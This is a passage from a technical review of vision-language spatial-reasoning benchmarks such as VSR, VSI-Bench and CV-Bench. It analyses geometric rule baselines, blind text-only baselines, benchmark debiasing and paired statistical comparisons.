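The 90° wedges probably reduce the rules' accuracy more. Suppose a clock's centre is 5 grid cells to the left of a chair's centre and 6 cells above it. The angle is atan2(−6, −5), or about −130°, which falls in the wedge for "above". The rule therefore marks "The clock is left of the chair" as false, although most people would accept it. If the clock were 6 cells to the left and 5 above, the rule would mark the caption as true. In ordinary English, the clock is both left of the chair and above it in either case.

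These errors fall mainly on true captions. Let q be the share of captions true in the viewer's frame for which the object also lies in the right wedge, and assume that the rule never accepts a false caption. On a balanced set of left and right items, its expected accuracy is then

(0.89q + 1)/2.

With q = 1, this gives the ideal 94%. If objects were equally likely to lie in any direction on the correct side, q would be 0.5, because the wedge covers 90° of that side's 180°, and accuracy would be 72%. The real q is probably higher, since people tend to choose "left of" for objects that are roughly side by side. To bring accuracy down to 60.7% with no other source of error, q would have to be about 0.24, which is hard to believe. Wedges could explain much of the shortfall on left and right, but not all of it.

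The rule for "inside" has an equally sharp cutoff. A cat sitting in a sink with its head above the rim might have a box 10 cells wide and 12 high, with the top two rows outside the sink's box. Five sixths of the cat's box lies within the sink's, but the rule returns "false" because it requires all of it to.

A learned model doesn't have to keep these edges. BERT-base first learned the wedges from SSTD, but training on VSR's human labels could then move each edge to where people put it. A rule could be adjusted in a similar way through one number, the angle φ by which an object may deviate from due left and still count as left. The clock deviates by about 50°, so the rule rejects it with φ = 45° and accepts it with φ = 60°. Azkune and colleagues kept SSTD's rules unchanged, which makes sense for testing whether the model had learned more than those rules. A rule with φ chosen using VSR's training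 items would be a fairer control for the broader question of whether the model had learned more than geometry.

### Missing and misplaced boxes

When the detector misses an object, the rules can decide fewer items, but they are no less accurate on the ones they decide. Their accuracy falls when the detector mislabels an object, such as calling a dog a cat, or misplaces a box, such as drawing it around only the visible half of a bench.

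Liu, Emerson and Collier left out of VSR any photograph in which COCO's annotations mark more than one example of either object, so the program should seldom have to choose among several chairs or people when it uses COCO's boxes. VinVL can still draw two boxes around one chair. The researchers also left out photographs in which either object covers fewer than 30,000 pixels, about a tenth of a 640 by 480 picture. The detector therefore doesn't have to find tiny objects, but two objects this large will often overlap, and when their centres are close together, a small error in a box can change the rule's answer.

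Results on a test set called COCO-Geom give a rough idea of how much misplaced boxes lower a rule's score. *SEER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether marking the relevant objects helps vision-language models, computed the correct answers to the set's 400 questions from COCO's boxes, so a rule that uses those boxes scores 100% by construction. When a vision-language model had to locate the two objects first, without seeing the possible answers, geometry applied to its boxes scored between 83.5% and 84.75%. This drop of about 16 points is due to misplaced boxes, since nothing else can go wrong on this set. The drop for VinVL's boxes on VSR may be quite different, because COCO-Geom deliberately includes hard cases such as overlapping objects and small margins.

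### Loose matches between phrases and rules

The rule that treats "on top of" as "above" works better for true captions than for false ones. If a lamp hangs over a table without touching it, the rule still marks "The lamp is on top of the table" as true.

People also find it hard to separate "on" from "above" and "below". For *SEER*, two annotators checked 120 multiple-choice questions, including 30 whose official answer was "on" and whose other options were "above" and "below". One annotator judged a second option valid too for 63% of these 30 questions, and the other for 53%. For each of the other groups of questions, the figure was at most about 3%. Because of this overlap, Liu and colleagues' main geometric rule doesn't try to choose between "above", "below" and "on".

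The rule that treats "outside" as "separated" makes the opposite error, rejecting statements that are true. If a dog stands outside a car, between the car and the camera, their bounding boxes overlap and the rule answers "false". Ambiguous English is unlikely to explain this error, because "outside", "inside" and "within" are among the relations on which VSR's annotators disagreed least.

### Depth

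The 17 relations don't include "behind" or "in front of", but depth still affects the ones that have rules. If a person is standing in front of a bus, the person's box may be entirely within the bus's box, and the rule then classifies the person as inside the bus.

Depth also affects "above" and "below", because distant objects on level ground appear higher in a photograph. If a level camera is at height H, a point at height z and distance d appears f(H − z)/d below the horizon, where f depends on the lens. With the camera at 1.5 metres, the centre of a dog 3 metres away, at a height of 0.3 metres, appears 0.4f below the horizon. The centre of a bicycle 15 metres away, at a height of 0.5 metres, appears only about 0.07f below it. Unless the two are far apart sideways, the rule labels the bicycle as above the dog, although both are on the ground. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou make the same point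 about their own "above" and "below" labels, which they computed from boxes in ordinary photographs.

No one has published a breakdown of the rules' errors by cause, so we can't say how many of the missing 39 points each cause accounts for. Of the five causes, only reference frames and depth come from limits of the flat picture. A better program could reduce the other three, and recent studies show by how much.

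### A better rule for left and right

The box-centre method that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested avoids two of these problems. Their detector, OWLv2, takes the object names from the caption as its input, so the program doesn't have to match them against a fixed list. It keeps the highest-scoring box for each name and compares only the horizontal centres, with no wedges. The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the method abstains when a score is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer items but should leave better boxes:

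| Threshold | What's Up: coverage (%) | What's Up: accuracy (%) | VSR left/right: coverage (%) | VSR left/right: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 77.5 |
| 0.05 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 98.9 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| 0.3 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 46.7 | 79.7 |

On VSR, dropping more than half of the items raised accuracy by only about two points, so boxes with low detector confidence explain few of the errors. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested a method that uses no boxes. It divides the image into patches, measures how well each patch matches an object's name, and uses those matches to estimate where the object is. It was right on 76.3% of all VSR items. Two quite different ways of finding the objects gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that most of the remaining errors arise after the objects have been found.

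The rules probably fail in part because comparing centres always gives either left or right. If a cat sits in the middle of a sofa with its centre two pixels left of the sofa's, the result is "left". This doesn't lower scores on What's Up, because in its left and right photographs one object really is beside the other. It can lower scores on VSR, where the caption "the cat is left of the sofa" may be false because the cat is on the sofa or in front of it.

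If the method gets the ideal 89% of true captions right and half of all captions are true, an overall accuracy of 77.5% means that it gets only about 66% of the false ones right. The wedge rule rejects too many true captions, and comparing centres seems to accept too many false ones, so a rule with an angle between 45° and 90° might do better than either.

Even without that improvement, the method scores higher on left and right than the best language model does on the whole VSR test set (74.5%). This suggests that Azkune and colleagues compared their model with a weak version of the geometric explanation. It doesn't show that the rule is better than the model, because the two scores cover different items.

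### More relations, or fewer items

Geometry does much worse when it has to cover every relation. In one test for *SEER*, Liu and colleagues used boxes from OWL-ViT, an earlier version of OWLv2, to answer multiple-choice questions about nine relations, including "on", "behind" and "in front of". They compared this method with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on the questions where OWL-ViT had found both objects. The questions came from GQA and Visual Genome, two collections of annotated photographs.

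| Method | GQA, 876 questions (%) | Visual Genome, 617 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometry on the detector's boxes | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the original image | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the two boxes drawn on the image | 70.0 | 68.7 |

The model's lead of more than 20 points is good evidence that this geometry doesn't account for its score. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses geometry for left and right, because the rule was also scored on questions about depth that can't be answered by comparing flat boxes.

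The main *SEER* method, by contrast, uses geometry only in clear cases. For questions about left and right, the centres of the two boxes must be at least half the picture's width apart. For "inside" and "contains", the share of the first box that lies within the second must differ by at least 0.5 from the share of the second that lies within the first. About 83% of the cat's box lies within the sink's. If the sink's box is 20 by 20 cells, the overlap covers 25% of it, so the difference is 0.58 and the cat counts as "inside" the sink, which it did not under SSTD's rule.

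This caution meant that the rule applied to only 97 of the 2,195 items (4.4%) in VSR's random test set. But it was useful where it did apply. Over 41,544 answers from two models to the GQA and Visual Genome questions, it decided 3,206, correcting 309 wrong answers and changing 96 right ones to wrong. A rule-based baseline can therefore look strong or weak depending on which items it has to answer.

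### Using boxes to check a model's answers

In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Imran and Lee (2026) instead tested whether the geometry of object boxes could reveal which of a model's answers were wrong. They asked two older models, BLIP-2 and CLIP, where one object in a VSR photograph was relative to another, and used a detector called GroundingDINO to supply the boxes. Their rule picks left or right if the box centres are further apart horizontally than vertically, and above or below otherwise, so it uses the same 90° wedges as the SSTD rule.

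Each answer gets a confidence score of 0.2 if it contradicts the rule. If it agrees, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, D/100), where D is the distance in pixels between the centres along the main direction. For example, an answer of "left" gets 0.8 when the centres are 60 pixels apart in that direction. The program then lowers the score if the detector had low confidence in the boxes.

Imran and Lee measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On 312 test items, geometry alone had an AUROC of 0.493 for BLIP-2 and 0.509 for CLIP. With so few items, neither figure can be distinguished from 0.5.

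A small trained classifier then combined the geometric score with box overlap, the detector's confidence and the model's own confidence. This raised AUROC to 0.674 for BLIP-2 and 0.583 for CLIP. For BLIP-2, removing the geometric score brought it back down to 0.503, so the score was essential to the combination despite being useless by itself. A plausible explanation is that agreement with the rule is informative only when the boxes are reliable and well apart, which would fit the results of *SEER*'s more cautious rule.

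These AUROC figures aren't accuracies, so they aren't comparable to the 60.7%. But they suggest that replacing VinVL with a newer detector would not be enough to make the wedge rule a strong control.

### Labels from people and labels from boxes

This analysis assumes that a rule and a label can disagree. On VSR they can, because people wrote the labels after looking at the photographs. If a box rule scored 95% on VSR, a model could pass the test by using the same simple comparison as a shortcut.

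In SSTD and COCO-Geom, a program computed the labels from bounding boxes. The rule therefore defines the correct answer, and a model that applies it is doing the task as designed. A rule-based baseline can't serve as a control on these datasets, because comparing a model with it amounts to comparing the model with the answer key. On COCO-Geom, four vision-language models scored between 41.75% and 63.5% with the original image, while the geometric rule scored about 84% using boxes located by a model. This gap shows that the vision-language models were bad at finding the objects or comparing their boxes, but it isn't evidence that applying the rule involves a better understanding of the scenes.

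What's Up is a less obvious case. Its labels record how someone physically arranged two objects. The box rule almost always agrees with these labels but doesn't define them, so a model that relied on the rule would be taking a shortcut.

Labels computed from boxes can also be poor English. To test image search, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou computed left and right labels from the centres of COCO's boxes, then looked at the photographs. One item described a person only 32 pixels in size as "a person to the left of a bus". In rooms with several chairs, "the chair" didn't refer to any chair in particular. Tightening the selection cut the main set of left and right items from 12,248 to 6,761. The discarded items were geometrically correct, but a person asked to label them might have given a different answer or none.

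## Shortcuts in the captions and answers: baselines that never see the image

Comparing a model with a box rule can only reveal shortcuts that use object positions. A model may instead rely on text priors, which the box rule ignores. To measure how much the text alone helps, researchers use a blind baseline, a model that gets the questions without the image or any object positions. If it scores above chance, the extra points must come from the text.

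### The book above the bus

In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce SpatialMQA, a rival dataset of 5,392 multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs. They criticise VSR, among other datasets, for including questions that a model can answer from prior knowledge. Their example is the caption "The book is above the bus", which a reader can guess is false without seeing the photograph. They also object that only 6% of VSR uses a viewpoint inside the picture. They don't explain this figure, but it may come from the 616 true left/right captions whose reference frames Liu, Emerson and Collier labelled, which make up 5.6% of VSR. If so, 6% is too high, because only 68 of those captions require the object's own viewpoint.

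Their only evidence about prior knowledge in VSR is this one example, since they ran no blind model on the dataset. The example is also weaker than it looks, because VSR's paired design should originally have given a caption about a book above a bus both a "true" and a "false" item, so guessing from common sense would not have helped. But the second round of checks removed 1,837 of the 12,809 original items, and some of these removals must have left items unpaired. If the checks removed implausible "true" items more often than others, guessing from common sense would help again.

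Later blind tests suggest that this effect is small. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) replaced the photographs with plain grey images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.9% on VSR with the grey images and 85.4% with the photographs. Seven of the eight other models they tested this way scored between 48.0% and 51.6%. The eighth scored 11.8%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. A model trained on VSR's captions may do better. BERT-base scored 62% without positions, though it also had the list of detected objects.

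Models can also favor one answer regardless of the question. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" to 74% of 1,218 VSR statements, and to 98.5% when the two options appeared in reverse order. LLaVA-NeXT-7B tended to pick whichever option came first. These habits help little on VSR, where always answering "true" gets only 51.4% of these statements right. The two models averaged 56.1% and 61.7% accuracy over both orders, while Idefics2-8B, which seldom changed its answer with the order, got about 77%. On a benchmark with less balanced answers, the same habits could raise a score.

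SpatialMQA shows that the list of options matters too. Without the photographs, people got 24.4% on 500 of its questions and GPT-4o got 27.8%, while random choice gets 27.2%. Human annotators judged that prior knowledge was enough to answer only 3 of the 500. But SpatialMQA leaves out options that contradict common sense, such as "above" for a motorcycle relative to a car. When every question had all six options, random choice fell to 17.2%, but GPT-4o still got 26.4% without the image by avoiding the absurd ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a block-counting task, where offering five candidate numbers can raise scores a lot even without the image.

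### Skewed answers in template-based benchmarks

People had to compare photographs to write VSR's paired captions. Many larger benchmarks instead use a program that fills templates from existing annotations, so their makers have less control over which answers occur. Two widely used examples are VSI-Bench, with 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench, with questions about photographs.

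*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025, later revised) reports strong regularities in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

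*ReVSI* (2026), an independent check of VSI-Bench, puts the share of "2" at 53% and finds that always answering "2" scores 62%. The score is higher than the share because VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. Its measure, mean relative accuracy, uses ten thresholds θ from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. An answer passes a threshold if

|answer − truth| / truth < 1 − θ,

and its score is the fraction of thresholds that it passes. If the truth is 3, an answer of "2" is off by a third and passes four thresholds, so it earns 0.4. VSI-Bench also leaves out objects that occur only once, to avoid trivial questions. This makes 2 the smallest possible count and helps explain why it is so common.

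### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary blind baseline can miss these regularities. A language model that has never seen VSI-Bench has no reason to expect "2", but it could learn to. Brown and colleagues therefore designed the Test-set Stress-Test, which measures how much a text-only model can learn from the benchmark's own questions and answers:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
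2. Train a language model on four parts, using only the text of the questions, the options and the correct answers.
3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different part held out, until each part has had its turn.

Each question gets its score from a model trained on other test questions but not on that one. Training on test questions is normally cheating, but these models are used only to examine the benchmark before its release.

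Each question x has a bias score s(x). For multiple-choice questions, s(x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct option, and for numerical questions it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. Suppose a question asks which is closer, some books or a lamp, and the correct answer is "books". A model trained on many similar questions might give "books" a probability of 0.9, so s(x) = 0.9. The benchmark's score on the Stress-Test is the average of s(x) over all questions.

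Some of that score may come from Qwen2-7B's earlier training. Brown and colleagues therefore also score the model before this training and subtract that score. If the model gave "books" a probability of 0.5 before this training, then 0.4 of the 0.9 came from patterns in the other test questions.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
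| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two template-based benchmarks have by far the largest gains. MMStar's designers selected its questions to require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind test would have shown little difference between them. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

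MMMU, a set of exam-style questions from many academic subjects, shows the opposite pattern. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from MMMU's test set, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge, which rebalancing the answers would not prevent.

Some of these gains depend on how they are measured. The gain on MMMU is 5.4 points if one counts how often the model's top choice is correct instead of averaging probabilities. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or split the benchmark differently. The VSI-Bench result was much more stable.

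Many models that never train on a benchmark's own answers do train on questions made in the same way from other scenes, and these have the same regularities. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the 20.4-point gain could easily take it for an improvement in spatial reasoning.

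### A random forest with hand-made features

Brown and colleagues also ran the Stress-Test with a random forest, a simpler program than the language model it replaced. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a learned series of checks such as "is this kind of object usually longer than a metre?". The researchers chose the facts, or features, that the trees could use, including the objects named in the question, the number of options, and statistics from the four training parts, such as the average size of each kind of object.

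The forest is the blind method most similar to the rule-based baseline. In both, people choose the program's inputs and can see afterwards what it relied on. But the geometric rules are fixed in advance and use positions, while the forest learns its checks from correct answers and uses only text.

The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each question type. On CV-Bench, the forest scored 56.1%, and random choice scored 41.8%.

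The VSI-Bench result partly reflects questions that share a video. When the questions are divided at random, the forest can train on some questions about a scene and be tested on others about it. A question about the order in which objects appear, for example, may reveal part of the answer to another. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part, the forest's score fell to 38.8%, losing nearly half of its lead over the frequency baseline. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, which suggests that it had mostly learned regularities that hold across scenes.

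Brown and colleagues did not run the Stress-Test on VSR. Anyone who does would need to group its items by caption, because two items with the same caption usually have opposite labels. If one were in the training parts and the other in the held-out part, a text-only model would tend to repeat the first label and get the second item wrong. Its score could then fall below chance and hide a real text prior.

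Features based on correct answers can also leak those answers. For example, a program can't compute how common a question's correct answer is for its pair of objects without knowing that answer. Brown and colleagues exclude such features and suggest a simple check that shuffling the correct answers in the held-out part doesn't change any of its features.

The forest did best on questions about the length of an object's longest side, with 61.4% compared with 29.9% for the frequency baseline. Almost all of this came from one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training parts. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. Guessing the average for a dishwasher one standard deviation larger gives an error of about 4%, which passes all ten thresholds and earns full marks. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so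 guessing the average for a light one standard deviation larger earns 0.2.

*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tested these averages more directly, by adding VSI-Bench's average object and room sizes to the prompts of models that also saw the video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.64 on object size and from 0.14 to 0.61 on the distance between objects. A shortcut would explain the first increase well. The second is harder to interpret, because someone who knows how long a sofa is can use it as a ruler to judge distances in the picture, which is a legitimate use of the image.

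### Removing the questions that can be guessed

A benchmark's designers can use the bias scores to decide which questions to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues propose that designers remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores, run the Stress-Test again on the rest, and repeat until they reach a limit on removals or no high scores remain. Rerunning the test matters because each removal changes the balance of the remaining answers. If a designer deleted most of the questions with the answer "2", for example, "3" might become the best guess.

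They made their main pruned dataset, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by writing separate filters for each type of question instead of using this automatic procedure. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), including questions about objects close to the average size of their kind. The scores below are for LLaVA-Video-7B before and after training on the 10,000 similar questions.

| Questions | Model | With video (%) | Blind (%) | Gap (points) |
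|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased | Before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased | After training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The trained model's blind score fell by 12.7 points and its score with video fell by 8.4, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting questions that are easy to guess should be expected to lower the blind score. The wider gap is more informative, but a smaller set of questions could also produce it by chance. To check this, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions at random in each of ten trials. The gap averaged 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the choice of questions must explain the increase. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points with the filters but averaged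 19.4 with random removal.

The automatic procedure did worse. When it removed the same share of questions, working within each question type, the trained LLaVA-Video model's gap rose to between 14.1 and 14.7. A version that removed only 19.5% of the questions, without balancing the types, left the gap at 12.4.

On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to remove, pruning 100 questions increased another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random removals. This is weak evidence that the procedure has little effect on sound benchmarks, because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

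Even after pruning, training on similar questions raised LLaVA-Video's score by 11.7 points without video and 17.4 points with it, so much of the improvement may still come from text. Pruning also changed what the benchmark measures, because it removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

These changes make it risky to judge a model by how far its score falls on the pruned set. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its smaller model scored 62.7% on VSI-Bench and 56.4% on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and treats this modest 6.3-point drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video's score dropped by 5.4 points before it had trained on any similar questions. The Ouroboros-Spatial model's score without the video would be better evidence.

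The other remedy is to write new questions. For *ReVSI*, researchers annotated the scenes again by hand, added objects that occur only once and selected objects of unusual size. The score from always giving the most common answer fell from 62.1% to 52.2% on counting and from 29.9% to 17.4% on object size. But it rose from 32.0% to 40.1% on distances between objects, so even careful rebuilding can make one type of question easier to guess.

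### Answers about blank images

Blind tests can also show whether a model still picks an answer when the image gives it no basis for one. Kancheti and colleagues added the option "Cannot determine from the image" to questions from thirteen spatial benchmarks and counted it as correct when the image was plain grey. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.4% when prompted to reason step by step first. Among the eight models trained for such reasoning, the rate ranged from 5.6% to 47.7%.

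One of these models, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, gave coordinates for it, and answered "below". The reasoning reads like a description of a picture, but its content can only have come from what the model had learned about caves and trees.

The specialised models' low scores are partly due to their prompts. Kancheti and colleagues gave each model the prompt it had trained with, and ViGoRL's includes an instruction to choose the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. The comparison between the two Qwen prompts is cleaner, because the longer one adds only a request to think first and an answer format. It suggests that writing out reasoning makes a model more likely to invent visual details.

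Without the extra option, the reasoning models gained less from their guesses. With grey images, seven of the eight averaged between 41.2% and 44.5% across the thirteen benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for random choice. The advantage over random choice was larger on template-based questions. ViGoRL scored 55.3% on CV-Bench's 2D questions and 65.0% on its 3D ones, while random choice scores 41.8% on CV-Bench as a whole.

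*ReVSI* reports a similar test with black videos, in which two models with almost equal scores on real videos behaved very differently. On questions about object size, InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0% with the real videos and 50.3% with black ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3% and 0.7%. InternVL could clearly get most of its score from typical sizes. Qwen's 0.7% doesn't prove that it ignores typical sizes in real videos, since it may not give an estimate when the video is black.

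Removing only the relevant object is a harder test. The researchers cut every frame that showed a given object and asked how many of them there were, so the correct answer was always zero. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99.8% of the questions correctly with a black video but only 34.7% when the rest of the scene was visible. Every model trained specifically on spatial questions scored below 9% in the second case. These errors depend on what that kind of room usually contains, and a fully black video would not have revealed how often Qwen makes them.

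### What a blind baseline can miss

Brown and colleagues point out that a small gain on the Stress-Test is only a lower bound. A stronger language model, or one with better training settings, might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. They also did not repeat the test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so they can't rule out that their filters created new regularities.

The bias scores of individual questions are less certain than the benchmark's overall score. In one comparison, only 68 VSI-Bench questions appeared on both the language model's list of 200 to remove and the random forest's list of 1,000. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about 39. Part of the disagreement may arise because the language model's list used the gain from training while the forest's used the full bias score, but a benchmark designer would still remove very different questions depending on the method.

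Blind baselines cannot find shortcuts that use the image, which is their most important limit for spatial relations. On VSR's left and right items, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's text-only guesser did no better than chance, but their rule comparing box centres, which is also a shortcut, did far better.

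## Comparing the model and the rules item by item

Neither a text prior nor SSTD's rules alone can explain the language model's whole score on VSR, but the model could use both. Overall accuracy can't show this because it leaves out which items a method gets right. Two methods with the same accuracy may succeed on different items, and a model can outscore the rules while still following them most of the time.

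### Results for each relation

Azkune and colleagues compared the rules with BERT-large on each of the 17 relations that have a rule. BERT-large was more accurate on 14, the two tied on "within" and "around", and the rules did better on "into".

The result for "into" means little, because the test set has only six "into" items and each one moves the accuracy by 17 points. The other relations also have small samples. About 770 items are spread over the 17 relations, an average of 45 each. With 45 items, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way.

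The consistency across relations is better evidence. If BERT-large and the rules were equally good, each would lead on about half of the 15 relations that were not ties, and the chance of BERT-large leading on at least 14 would be 16 in 32,768, or about 0.05%.

The rules may look somewhat worse in this comparison than they are. When the program can't find both objects, it tosses a coin, and neither the paper nor Salaberria Saizar's thesis specifies whether the accuracies for each relation include those answers. Both describe the comparison as limited to relations that boxes can settle. That is a selection of relations, not of items, so the coin tosses are probably included. If so, the rules' expected accuracy over all 770 items is

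(510 × 60.7 + 260 × 50) / 770 = 57.1%,

which is 3.6 points below their accuracy on the items they decided. The effect would be larger for relations whose captions often mention people, because "person" seldom matches VinVL's names. If half of a relation's items were coin tosses and the rule was right on 70% of the others, the reported accuracy would be only 60%. Leaving out the tosses could therefore reverse some of BERT-large's narrower leads.

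It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from better use of positions. SSTD training raised BERT-base's accuracy by 14.4 points on projective relations such as "left of" and "above", so positions matter there. On topological relations, which include "inside" and "contains", the same training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Most topological relations have no rule, so accuracy could have risen on the few that do even though the average fell. But the model may still beat the rules on "inside" mainly because of what it has learned about objects and captions.

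### Two scores for two sets of items

In Azkune and colleagues' main comparison, the rules scored 60.7% on about 510 items and the best model scored 74.5% on all 2,024. The gap is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 4 points for the rules and 2 for the model, but we can't tell from it how the model did on those 510 items.

Suppose the model also got 60.7% of the 510 items right. To reach 74.5% overall, it would need

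(0.745 × 2,024 − 0.607 × 510) / 1,514 = 79%

on the remaining 1,514 items. That would be a high score on items that include "behind" and "facing away from", and BERT-large's lead on most relations with a rule makes it unlikely. But the two headline figures don't exclude it. The model's accuracy on the same 510 items would settle the matter, and Azkune and colleagues don't report it.

### Good rules plus a text prior

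The overall score also can't exclude a more capable mixture of shortcuts. Imagine a program that applies ideal geometric rules wherever a relation has one and relies on a text prior everywhere else. An ideal picture-plane rule would score about 94% on left and right, and 38% of VSR's items have a rule. BERT-base without positions scored about 62%. Together these figures give

0.38 × 94 + 0.62 × 62 = 74.2%,

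where the 0.62 is the share of items without a rule and the 62 is the accuracy of the text prior. The result is almost exactly the language model's own score.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 94% is an estimate for left and right only, and the calculation applies it to all 17 relations.
- The program finds both objects in every item that has a rule. The actual program managed this for about two thirds of them, although a language model that knows a man is a person should do better.
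- The text prior is as good on the items without a rule as on VSR as a whole. The 62% also comes from a model that had the list of detected objects, so it isn't what the caption alone can provide.
- The program ignores the text prior on items that have a rule. Using it there as well could raise the score, at least when the rules are imperfect.

The result depends heavily on how good the rules are:

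| Rules | Accuracy of the rules (%) | Items they decide (%) | Expected overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSTD's rules | 60.7 | 38 | 61.5 |
| As accurate as comparing box centres on left and right | 77.5 | 38 | 67.9 |
| Ideal rules, present object matching | 94 | 25 | 70.0 |
| Ideal rules, perfect object matching | 94 | 38 | 74.2 |

A mixture of rules and priors would reach 74.5% only if the rules were right on about 95% of the items they decide. If the rules were only as accurate as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's box-centre method, the mixture would fall more than 6 points short. Rules plus priors could therefore explain the model's score, but only if the model has learned much better geometry than anyone has demonstrated on VSR with a fixed rule.

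Under the mixture, accuracy should also be about 94% on relations with a rule and 62% on the rest, a difference the overall score doesn't show. BERT-base got 75% on "behind", which has no rule, so this exact mixture can't be right. However, a defender of the explanation could add a rule that infers depth from box sizes, then another for the next relation that doesn't fit. Comparing individual answers is a better test, because each added rule then has to predict which items the model gets wrong.

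### A paired comparison

A paired comparison scores the rules and the model on the same items and sorts the items into four groups by whether each method was right or wrong. The invented numbers below describe two models, A and B, on 500 items that the rules could decide.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a: rules right, model right | 290 | 225 |
| b: rules right, model wrong | 10 | 75 |
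| c: rules wrong, model right | 85 | 150 |
| d: rules wrong, model wrong | 115 | 50 |

In both columns, the rules are right on 300 items (60%) and the model on 375 (75%), so a paper that reported only accuracies would not distinguish the two models.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It ignores the items on which both methods were right or both were wrong, since these don't favour either one. Its statistic is

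(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Model A gets 75²/95 = 59 and model B gets 75²/225 = 25, so both are clearly more accurate than the rules.

Whether a model follows the rules depends on how often their answers match, which the test doesn't show. On true/false items, the model and the rules give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of matching answers is (a + d)/n, where n is the number of items. This share is 81% for model A and 55% for model B.

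Raw agreement can mislead, because accurate methods agree often whatever they do. Two methods that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of true/false items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the model's accuracy is p and the rules' accuracy is q, unrelated errors would produce an expected agreement of

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and kappa is (observed agreement − E) / (1 − E). Here E = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.55)/0.45 = 0.58 for model A and 0 for model B. It can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ, and the highest possible value for these accuracies is 0.67, so model A is close to the maximum.

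Model A gets 97% of items right when the rules are right, but only 42.5% when the rules are wrong. This difference is called the shortcut gap. Model A behaves like a program that follows the rules and corrects some of their mistakes. Model B gets 75% right in both cases, so knowing whether the rules get an item right doesn't help predict whether Model B will.

Azkune and colleagues could have filled in this table from answers they already had. A table for VSR should leave out the coin tosses, because they would hide agreement. If model A agreed with the rules on 81% of 510 decided items and on half of 260 tosses, its overall agreement would be only 70.5%. Kappa should also be calculated separately for each common relation, because some relations may be easy for both methods and others hard for both.

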